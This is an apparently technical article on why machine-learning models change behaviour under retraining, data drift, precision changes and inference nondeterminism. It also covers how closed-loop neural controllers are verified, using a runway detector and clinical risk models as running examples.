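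To explain this, Summers and Dinneen changed one starting weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number can represent, and the resulting networks disagreed on 10.6 per cent of the images. After three rounds of training, one such pair had accuracies of 41 and 31 per cent, although both networks finished at about 90 per cent. Training amplifies any difference, however small, so its source hardly matters. The effect needs at least one hidden layer. In linear models, a one-bit change altered no decisions. The effect was also weaker on an easy task, recognising handwritten digits, where a one-bit change caused 0.30 per cent disagreement and all sources together caused 0.56 per cent.

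A manufacturer that records the training set S and the seed r may still be unable to reproduce its model's weights. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) reported considerable variation between runs of a Go-playing program with the same seed. Summers and Dinneen could switch off the non-repeatable operations in their library, but this reduced speed by about 15 per cent.

New data add another source of change because they alter what the network should learn as well as the path it takes in training. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which developers retrain a general pre-trained model on the old and new data together, and notes that this causes many negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) says these flips are most likely when the update adds classes. If the detector has to learn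 "helipad" as well as "runway" and "taxiway", the new class competes with the old ones for scores and can shrink their margins.

Training settings affect how much results vary between runs. Jordan removed random cropping and flipping from one set of CIFAR-10 runs and 80 per cent of the training images from another. Average accuracy fell to about 87.5 per cent in both sets, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as high in the set without cropping and flipping as in the set with fewer images.

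### How many training runs are enough?

A manufacturer can use the same protocol for the runway detector. It sets aside a fixed collection of images, retrains the model while changing one source of variation at a time, and stores every model's decision on every image. In a final series of retraining runs, it changes everything that a real update would change, including the data.

A few retraining runs are enough to estimate average churn, because five models already form ten pairs. On 10,000 images, a churn of 5 per cent between one pair has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Estimating how much accuracy varies between runs takes more runs, because the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 35 per cent with five runs and 7 per cent with 100.

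Finding the individual images at risk takes the most work. If 5 per cent of retrainings change the decision on an image, the manufacturer needs 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the change at least once, and 299 runs if only 1 per cent do. That many runs is practical for a small network, but on ImageNet Summers and Dinneen trained only 20 networks per source.

An alternative that takes less compute is to find the images whose predictions are most likely to change. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) tested this on chemistry data by training one extra model on a bootstrap sample (a random draw from the original data, of the same size and with repeats allowed). Ranking the test items by disagreement between the two models found more of the later changes than ranking them by a single model's output uncertainty.

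A useful report would give the churn and the negative flips, state the denominator of each percentage, and identify the images whose decisions change most often. It would also repeat the comparison for subgroups and adverse conditions. Counting flips on clean images is not enough, because an update can leave a decision correct but less robust. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that a small disturbance may then cause an error in the new version that it did not cause in the old one.

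### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain the reason for testing several models under adverse conditions. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on data like the training data. The standard test cannot distinguish between these models, even if they behave very differently under other conditions.

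The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They tested each copy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the same photographs with strong artificial damage, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
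| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

On pixelated images, most of the networks would have an accuracy between 15 and 25 per cent, so a developer who trained only once could have got a network at either end of that range by chance. The developer could not have told which from the ordinary test, since D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a network's accuracy on that test and its accuracy on damaged images.

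Pairs of networks disagreed on 16 per cent of the ordinary photographs and 51 per cent of the ObjectNet ones. Part of this increase reflects lower accuracy, because networks that are usually wrong can give many different wrong answers. But accuracy on ObjectNet also varied more than it would if errors fell at random. A larger network with far more pre-training handled damaged images better, but its accuracy on the contrast test still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary photographs.

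The medical evidence is less conclusive. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Ten models for skin conditions varied in accuracy more than chance would easily explain on one of the four skin types tested, a result D'Amour and colleagues describe as exploratory. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) tested four network designs on scans, X-rays and blood-cell images. Equally valid models gave conflicting predictions, though less often when larger networks raised the accuracy.

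Seed variation also makes it harder to show that a new model is better than the old one. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) simulated comparisons of medical imaging models and found that such claims need more evidence when seed variation is taken into account.

### Risk estimates for individual patients

In medicine, retrained models often differ mainly because the number of patients is small. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, studied models that estimate a patient's risk, for example of dying after a heart attack. They call a model stable if developing it again on another sample of the same size would give similar risks, which is a form of retraining stability. They distinguish four levels of stability: in the average risk, the distribution of risks,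 the risks of subgroups and the risks of individuals.

Their method needs no new patients. The developers draw a bootstrap sample from their data, repeat the whole model-building process on it, and apply the resulting model to the original patients. They do this at least 200 times and compare each patient's new predicted risks with the original prediction. If doctors act on a risk threshold, a patient's classification instability index is the share of bootstrap models that put the patient on the opposite side of the threshold from the original model.

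Riley and Collins measured how much predicted risks change when a model is retrained, using data on 40,830 heart-attack patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. When they built a simple model with seven predictors on all the patients, the retrained models' risks differed from the original ones by only 0.0027 on average. With a random subset of 300 patients, 21 of whom died, the average difference was 0.03. But for a patient with an original risk of 0.5, the retrained models predicted risks ranging from 0.1 to 0.8.

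The amount of change also depended on the method and its settings. With 752 patients, which met the researchers' minimum for this problem, the predictions of a regression that shrinks weak predictors changed by 0.019 on average. Those of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, changed by 0.047 with the software's default settings but by only 0.019 when the researchers limited the depth of the trees.

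Decisions can change much more in small studies. *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly* applied the method to a model that predicts from brain scans whether a drug will help patients with a rare hormone disorder, using only 49 patients. On average, 26.3 per cent of the bootstrap models classified a patient differently from the published model, and for six patients, most of the bootstrap models did.

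Riley and Collins acknowledge that the bootstrap shows how much the model depends on which patients happened to be in the sample, but only for the population the sample came from. A hospital with different patients would have to validate the model on its own data.

### New versions of language models

Companies that build on hosted language models do not control when those models are updated. The vendor retires versions on a published schedule, and customers must move to the successor or lose access. These updates go beyond retraining with another seed, since successive versions may differ in size, data and training method.

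A model's average score can rise after an update even when there are many negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Sheng and Lu compared old and new versions of four families of openly available models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. One of their tests was HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In five updates, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the HumanEval problems included in the comparison. Each new version failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, although average accuracy across all task types rose in every update.

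Hosted models often give different answers to the same request, so a single change from right to wrong may be chance. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) asked commercial models each question 50 times before and after an update and tested whether the success rate had changed by more than chance would explain. In all nine combinations of update and benchmark, some questions became reliably easier for the model and others reliably harder.

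Results are hard to interpret without repeated tests. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that code from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change to the vendor's infrastructure was the cause, but random variation in the output could also explain the difference.

The wording of a prompt also affects how much a model's decisions change after an update. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested replacing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with version 3.5 for judging whether documents answer search queries. The regression rate was 4.8 per cent with one standard prompt and 11.5 per cent with another. Returning to the older version can cause more regressions than the upgrade did.

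Model updates are particularly likely to cause regressions on requirements that the prompt doesn't state. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested updates of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 and found regressions in 22.9 per cent of the pairs of prompt and requirement. Regressions of more than 20 per cent were almost twice as common when the prompt did not mention the requirement. After one minor GPT-4o update, the model was 48 per cent less likely to produce text that readers could skim, unless the prompt asked for it.

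### Reducing churn

**Ensembles** average the scores of several networks. The random part of the average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of networks, so fewer inputs have a margin small enough for it to reverse the decision. Summers and Dinneen measured the effect on CIFAR-10:

| Networks averaged | Training cost | Disagreement between two ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 10.7% |
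| 2 | 2× | 6.9% |
| 5 | 5× | 4.1% |
| 20 | 20× | 2.0% |
| 5 snapshots from one training run | 1× | 6.1% |

The snapshots are copies of a single network, saved at intervals during training. Using them avoids the extra training, but the aircraft's computer still has to run all five on every image. An ensemble does not copy the old version's errors, but it keeps any error that every training run produces. The experiment varied only the randomness of training, so it does not show how far averaging reduces churn from new data.

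**Distillation** trains the new version to imitate the old one. For each training image, the target is a weighted average of the correct answer and the old version's scores. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is equivalent to training under an explicit limit on churn. Developers must do a little extra work to keep the old version and run it on the training data, but the finished model is no slower.

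The method can also pass the old version's mistakes on to the new one. Suppose the old detector scored an image of a runway 0.9 for "taxiway" and 0.1 for "runway". If the old scores have a weight of 0.4, the target for "runway" is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, and training still favours the right answer. With a weight of 0.6, the target falls to 0.46, and the new version learns to repeat the error. Developers can avoid this by giving the old scores less weight on images that the old version got wrong, provided the labels are right.

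Limiting churn also limits improvement, because churn is at least the difference between the old and new models' error rates. If the old detector is wrong on 5 per cent of images and the manufacturer allows 1 per cent churn, the new detector will still be wrong on at least 4 per cent.

**Warm starts** begin training from the old version's weights instead of random ones. This usually saves training time but does not guarantee similar decisions. When Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 rounds and then let them differ, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start. Faults can also carry over from the starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained five copies of the language model BERT, then ran further training 20 separate times from each copy. In a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, models from the same pre-trained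 copy tended to rely on gender stereotypes to a similar degree. Weight interpolation, a related technique, blends the old and new weights after training.

Developers can also keep both versions and combine their outputs. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, report less churn than with existing methods and less computation than with ensembles. It is hard to know when to trust the old version. Sheng and Lu used the old language model for the 10 per cent of requests that seemed most likely to have regressed. This repaired some negative flips but also lost correct new answers. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

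### Does it matter if average accuracy stays the same?

Jordan's experiments provide the best evidence that variation between seeds is mostly harmless to overall performance. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings. Their average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 percentage points. When he split the test images into two halves, the quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other.

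The apparent differences in quality therefore came almost entirely from the limited number of test images. Jordan estimates that on an unlimited supply of similar images, the networks' accuracies would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. He also derives an approximate formula for two-class problems, in which the variance of the test error between runs is the average error rate divided by twice the number of test images. The formula assumes that if, for example, 30 per cent of the networks assign an image to a class, it belongs there about 30 per cent of the time. For a detector with a 5 per cent error rate and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation of the test error is 0.16 points, even if every run is equally good. A manufacturer that trains many detectors and keeps the one with the highest test score would therefore gain almost no accuracy on new images.

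Jordan reports two exceptions. First, some training processes are erratic. When the larger version of BERT was trained further on a small language task, its true accuracy varied by about 2 points between runs. Second, accuracy varies more on data unlike the training data. On ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, the standard deviation was 0.26 points, compared with 0.03 on ordinary photographs. This agrees with the results of D'Amour and colleagues on damaged images.

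Researchers on multiplicity are concerned with individual decisions, which can depend on the seed. In Jordan's own data, 36 per cent of the networks classified one test image correctly and the rest got it wrong. If the input were a loan application, the applicant could be refused because of the seed alone. Watson-Daniels and colleagues note that an updated model may deny loans to people the lender would previously have approved, even if it is more accurate on average. Marx and colleagues argue that people whose prediction depends on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result.

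It is less certain how often retraining a model changes what happens to people, because a human often makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, notes that earlier research had generally not tested whether differences between models affect the decisions of the people who use them.

The two positions are compatible because one concerns the number of errors and the other concerns whom they affect. If a new detector misses different runways but no more of them, the average risk across a fleet of aircraft stays about the same. But a frozen detector repeats its mistakes, so at an airport where the old version always found the runway, the new one could miss it on every approach in similar light.

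## How can behaviour change over time without retraining?

A model's behaviour in service can change even when its weights are frozen. Over months, the world around it changes. The computer that runs the model may calculate slightly differently from the one that trained it, or even from one request to the next. If the model steers a machine, each output affects the next input, so small errors can grow within seconds.

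### Changed inputs and changed answers

Drift can affect either factor of

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

where p(x) is how often an input x occurs and p(y | x) is how likely y is to be the right answer for it. If an airline adds winter routes, p(x) changes, because the runway detector receives more images with low sun. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If an airport turns a runway into a taxiway, p(y | x) changes, because the same picture now has a different right answer. This is concept drift.

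Covariate shift can raise the error rate even if the model's output for every possible image stays the same. Suppose the detector misses the runway in 6 per cent of images with low sun and in 1 per cent of all others. If low sun rises from 20 to 40 per cent of landings, the overall miss rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent.

An operator can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone. One common measure, which banks use to check credit scores, is the population stability index (PSI). The operator sorts the inputs into bins and compares each bin's current share, q, with its share in the reference data, p:

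PSI = sum over all bins of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

| Height of the sun | Reference share p | Current share q | (q − p) × ln(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Low | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.241 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 is a major shift, so 0.241 would justify a closer look. The rule does not adjust for sample size. In a month with 20 landings, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.1 about a third of the time, but with 2,000 landings, chance would rarely push it above 0.005.

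Conditions can change while the PSI stays low. For example, low sun and wet tarmac could start to occur together more often while the share of each stays the same. The index also cannot detect concept drift. After the runway becomes a taxiway, the images still fall into the same bins.

### Right answers that arrive late or never

To detect concept drift, the operator needs the correct answers for cases the model has handled in service, and these often take time to arrive. If a model predicts whether a patient will die or go to hospital within 90 days, it can take 90 days to find out whether today's prediction was right.

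The outcomes needed to check a model's predictions are sometimes never recorded. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes monthly checks on two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One predicts whether patients will be readmitted, but the hospital's records may miss readmissions to other hospitals. Treatment can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm in the records, if a doctor acts on it and saves the patient.

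Nobody draws the correct boxes for the runway detector on footage from ordinary flights. After landing, an airline could use the aircraft's recorded position and a survey of the airport to calculate where the runway should have appeared, but an outdated survey would hide the change the airline was trying to detect.

### A risk score for five million veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a statistical model to estimate each patient's risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. Its developers trained it on records from 2016, and it entered service in January 2019. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the original coefficients to the records of more than five million veterans in each of five years and compared the scores with the patients' outcomes. The study classed the 10% of patients with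 the highest scores as high-risk.

| Scores from December | Average predicted risk | Actual rate | High-risk patients who had the outcome | Outcomes among high-risk patients, as a share of all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48% |

Performance was steady until the COVID-19 pandemic. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, the share of high-risk patients who went to hospital or died fell by 4 percentage points. Kolla and colleagues estimate that there were 18,288 additional false positives in this period. The health service uses the high-risk group to track how many seriously ill veterans receive palliative care, and that figure becomes less reliable as the group includes more patients who are not seriously ill.

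The high-risk tenth of patients contained roughly half of all outcomes throughout, so the model still ranked patients about as well as before. The share of high-risk patients who had the outcome fell almost entirely because the outcome became less common overall. If the high-risk tenth had contained exactly the same share of outcomes in 2020 as in 2016, 14.4 per cent of high-risk patients would have had the outcome, almost the same as the actual figure.

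The inputs changed too. Kolla and colleagues compared each variable's average in the first and last years and divided the difference by the variable's standard deviation. Nineteen variables shifted by at least 0.1, including hospital admissions, office visits and the use of telehealth. By comparison, the rise in the share of women from 8.0 to 9.6 per cent was a shift of about 0.06. When the team removed the influential and shifted variables and retrained the model, performance declined just as much. The average predicted risk was also the same in 2016 and 2020, while the actual rate fell by a fifth. Together, these results suggest concept drift. An alarm on the inputs would have gone off, but it would have flagged variables whose removal did not help.

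### How common is decline, and can monitoring catch it?

Many clinical models seem to keep performing well over time. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed predictions of kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two hospitals. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The standard deviation of AUROC across the years was at most half a percentage point. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested models on Hong Kong patients from 2018. A model trained on 2008 data scored 0.85, and one trained on 2017 data scored 0.88.

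However, AUROC measures only ranking, which also held up in the veterans' model, so it can stay high while other errors grow. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model trained on emergency-department data from 2016 and 2017 to predict admissions. Over the next six years, its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 in training. But its average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42, mostly because of the years 2020 to 2022. A hospital using the forecast to plan beds would notice this error despite the excellent AUROC.

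The Vanderbilt team therefore also divides the number of readmissions by the number predicted. For the veterans' model, this ratio would have fallen from about 1.0 for the 2016 scores to 0.8 for the 2020 scores.

Monitoring also needs a rule for deciding when a change is more than chance. One source of such rules is statistical process control, a method from factory quality control. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a model that predicts blood-culture results. A typical rule raises an alarm when a monthly figure is more than three standard errors from its usual value. Suppose a hospital flags 1,000 patients a month and 18.3 per cent of them usually have the predicted outcome. The standard error is 1.2 points, so the alarm goes off below 14.6 per cent. If the true figure falls to 14.3 per cent,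 the chance of an alarm is about 60 per cent each month. With 100 flagged patients a month, it is about 1 per cent, so a small hospital could go years without noticing the same decline.

### From the trained model to the target computer

A model can also change between training and deployment. Developers remove the parts used only in training and often save the model in another file format. They may also optimise it for the target computer, for example by using numbers with fewer digits.

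Storing weights between −1 and 1 in 8 bits allows 256 values, about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes each weight by up to 0.004. In a neuron that adds 1,000 weighted inputs of size 1, these errors could add up to 4, but they usually cancel enough to leave a total of about 0.07. If no class score changes by more than 0.07, a decision could change only if the top score leads the next by 0.14 or less.

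EASA expects applicants to set tolerances for how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's, and then check that the conversion has preserved the required properties. An optimisation that affects behaviour goes back to the learning process for verification. Applicants must also assess differences between the development and target computers, such as their mathematical libraries, unless they verify everything on the target. EASA warns that graphics processors will need separate guidance, partly because the timing of their internal operations can vary.

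ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), which gives guidance for European space projects, suggests repeating the tests after any such optimisation and again on the target hardware. It also names tools that search for inputs on which a model and its reduced-precision version disagree. Ordinary test images may include few such inputs, because most lie far from the model's decision boundary. Radiation can also alter a stored weight after launch, and the handbook proposes deliberately flipping bits to test the effect on the model.

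### Why identical prompts can give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and at temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring one. In practice, the same prompt often still produces different answers, even though this rule should make them identical.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words giving Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

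The differences begin with rounding, which makes sums depend on the order of addition. The effect is much larger in bfloat16, a common number format for models, than in double precision. In bfloat16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078125. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds back to 1.

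Rounding alone does not explain why two identical requests would add numbers in different orders. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the many parallel threads of a graphics processor, which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab calls this explanation incomplete, because the same multiplication on the same processor gave exactly the same result 1,000 times. The lab attributes the difference to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and its software chooses the order of addition according to the size of the batch, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. When the lab used software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, which supports this explanation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also favours it.

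Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same text both alone and in a batch of 32, using 16-bit numbers. The preferred token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, always where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3 per cent of all steps had a gap that small. With 32-bit numbers, no token changed.

A single test can easily miss the problem. In the same study, texts of 512 tokens gave identical scores at every batch size tested. Texts of 384 tokens also gave identical scores in a batch of 32, but more than half of their margins changed slightly in batches of 8 and 16.

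Small changes in hardware or batch size can have large effects on models that reason at length before answering. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across these combinations was 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero with 32-bit numbers. Part of this spread arises because the test is small, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was 1.04 points.

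Each remedy has a drawback. Calculating in 32 bits roughly doubles the memory and computation needed. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, software with a fixed order of addition took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. The serving system SGLang has since adopted this approach, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *LLM-42* (2026) keeps the fast calculation but checks its tokens against a repeatable one. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained models to have larger margins. The share of answers that changed fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent, but accuracy also fell, by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

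The batching problem could affect a ground server that analyses images from many aircraft, but not a flight computer that always processes one image at a time with the same software.

### When outputs shape the next inputs

Every token a language model writes becomes part of its next input, so one changed token can alter everything after it. If 0.19 per cent of tokens change, as in the 62 cases above, and the changes are independent, a 1,000-token answer has an 85 per cent chance of containing at least one changed token.

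A model that steers a machine has a similar loop. Let xₜ be the state of the machine at step t, for instance how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway. The controller π chooses a steering command uₜ = π(xₜ), and the machine moves to

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

where f describes its physics. Closed-loop stability means that the state stays near its target, here x = 0, or returns to it after a disturbance.

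Engineers usually prove this with a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. It must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the last condition as

V(xₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − κ) × V(xₜ)

for some κ above zero. The condition has to hold throughout a region that the machine cannot leave once inside. Every path that starts there then leads to the target, so the region is part of what engineers call the region of attraction.

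As an example, suppose that without steering the aircraft's offset would grow by 10 per cent every second, and the controller moves the aircraft back by 0.6 times the offset:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ − 0.6xₜ = 0.5xₜ

With V(x) = |x|, the condition holds for κ = 0.5. An offset of 8 metres shrinks to 4, 2 and then 1.

Real steering has a limit. If it can move the aircraft at most 2 metres per second, an offset of 19 metres becomes 1.1 × 19 − 2 = 18.9 metres and slowly shrinks, but an offset of 21 metres becomes 21.1 metres and keeps growing. The region of attraction is therefore every offset below 20 metres, and a claim that the controller is stable is incomplete without that figure.

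The same method can account for disturbances. If gusts push the aircraft by up to 0.5 metres per second and the steering is within its limit, then V(xₜ₊₁) ≤ 0.5V(xₜ) + 0.5. An aircraft that starts within 1 metre of the centreline therefore stays within 1 metre, although it may never settle exactly on the line.

### A verified neural controller

Nobody can check the condition by hand for a neural controller. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) trained a controller with 177 parameters together with a second network that serves as V. They built some versions of the second network so that V is always positive away from the target, so for those they only had to prove that V falls. The program divides a region of states into small boxes and uses an exact solver to check whether V falls everywhere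 in each box. If it does, the program adds a ring of states around the region and tries again.

One task was to balance a pendulum upright. The state is the pendulum's angle and speed of rotation, so areas are in radians times radians per second. Over five training runs with the best design of V, the certified region had an average area of 821, compared with 324 for a simple quadratic V. Training and proof took about four minutes per run. The region is large partly because the motor's maximum torque is about eight times what it takes to hold the pendulum horizontal.

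The other task was to keep a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second on a circular path with a radius of 10 metres. The state is the vehicle's distance from the path and its error in direction. The certified area averaged 24 metre-radians with the neural V and 56 with the quadratic one, so the more flexible neural function is not always better.

These proofs leave out a small zone around the target, where V falls so little that rounding errors could affect the result, so they do not show that the pendulum or vehicle settles exactly on its target. They also assume that the equations of motion are exact and that the controller receives the exact state, which a camera only estimates.

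Another assumption appears in a drone stability benchmark from the verification competition described by Ladner and colleagues. The benchmark replaces the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to approximate it, to make the problem easier for the solvers. A proof for this benchmark applies to the actual drone only if the approximation error is small enough.

A certified region can also be smaller than the region where a controller actually works. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) proved that a neural controller can hold an iron ball in the air with a magnet, and numerical checks indicated that the controller works over a larger region than the proof guarantees.

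### Why small errors can add up

A controller can be perfectly robust to changed inputs and still fail. If it always outputs zero, sensor noise can't affect its output, but in the taxiing example an offset of 1 centimetre would grow to 1.2 metres in 50 seconds.

Suppose instead that a controller's output is wrong by at most e at every step, and that the loop multiplies any existing offset by a. After n steps the errors can add up to

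e × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

With e = 1 centimetre and n = 50:

| What the loop does to an existing offset | Factor a | Largest offset after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 0.5 | 2 cm |
| Leaves it unchanged | 1 | 50 cm |
| Increases it by 10 per cent | 1.1 | 11.6 m |

The error at each step is the same in all three rows, so a test or proof about single outputs cannot distinguish them.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a network trained to copy an expert controller may not inherit its stability, even if the machine is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. They construct two machines, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own machine but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the recorded demonstrations which machine it has. A network that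 does nothing would keep either machine stable but would not copy the expert. A smooth network that does copy the expert destabilises one of the machines, and its error then grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a simulation of such a system, sending random commands or none eventually worked better than every learned controller tested.

The result is a worst case for networks that learn only from demonstrations. It does not apply if the learner knows the machine's physics. Simple imitation also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. Controllers that plan several actions at a time did better in the experiments.

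### Following the machine through time

Reachability analysis addresses accumulation by calculating which states the machine could be in after each step. The engineer starts with the set of all possible initial states, computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the machine could reach one step later, and repeats this from the new set. If none of the sets contains a dangerous state, the machine is safe for that number of steps.

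In the taxiing example, suppose the aircraft starts within 1 metre of the centreline and gusts add at most 0.1 metres of deviation each second. The aircraft must then be within 0.6 metres after one second, 0.4 after two and 0.3 after three, and the bound approaches 0.2 metres.

The sets have to be tight. Without gusts, the true range halves every second. But if a program starts from a range of ±1 metre and bounds 1.1x and −0.6x separately, it adds ±1.1 and ±0.6 to get ±1.7. After five seconds its range is ±14 metres, although the aircraft is within about 3 centimetres of the centreline. Separate bounds are also too wide for a single output, but here the excess multiplies at every step. Li and colleagues limit this excess by writing the bounds in terms of x.

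*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) combined bounds on the networks' outputs with a model of the aircraft's motion and verified that neither of the two systems it studied could reach a near mid-air collision.

Bak and Tran found the early ACAS Xu system unsafe by working backwards from every situation in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude. They calculated which situations one second earlier could have led there. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, then ran the networks at each grid point to check whether they would have given the advice needed to reach the later situation. They continued until no earlier situation remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. When the rounded version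 failed, they made the grid finer until they also found collisions in the original system. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded version safe.

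## Can a model have one property without the other?

A model can be robust to changed inputs even if retraining would alter many of its decisions, and a training process can reliably produce the same fragile model. This is because input robustness depends on how far the inputs lie from a model's decision boundary, while retraining stability depends on how far that boundary moves between training runs.

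### Four detectors

Consider a detector with a single input x that fires when x is at least a threshold t, which training determines. The manufacturer tests it at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and sensor noise can change x by up to 0.05. The noise cannot change any of the four decisions if t is more than 0.05 away from every test point. Four training processes might give these results:

| Thresholds from successive runs | Distance to nearest test point | Robust to the noise? | Churn between runs | Stable under retraining? |
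|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating between 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.10 | Yes | 25% | No |
| Always 0.41 | 0.01 | No, fails at 0.4 | 0% | Yes |
| Between 0.49 and 0.51 | At least 0.09 | Yes | 0% | Yes |
| Alternating between 0.39 and 0.41 | 0.01 | No, fails at 0.4 | 25% | No |

A model can have either property without the other. Suppose a detector's threshold alternates between 0.3 and 0.5 from run to run. The detector fires at 0.4 only when the threshold is 0.3, so one decision in four changes with every run. Noise cannot change any decision at either threshold, so the detector is robust but not stable. If the threshold is 0.41 after every run, the decisions are stable, but noise of 0.01 is enough to make the detector fire at 0.4.

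A manufacturer that trains a detector only once and gets a threshold of 0.5 cannot tell whether the next training run will give 0.3 or 0.49, no matter how thoroughly it tests the first one.

Neither robustness nor stability makes a detector correct. The detectors with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 are both robust at 0.4, but one must be wrong there. If every run produced a threshold of 2, the detector would be perfectly stable. It would also be robust, since noise would have to exceed 1.2 to change any of the four decisions, but it would never fire.

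The results also depend on where the inputs lie. If the inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, every threshold in the table would have 10 per cent of inputs within 0.05 of it, so all the detectors would be equally robust. Churn would be 20 per cent for thresholds alternating between 0.3 and 0.5, but 2 per cent for thresholds alternating between 0.39 and 0.41.

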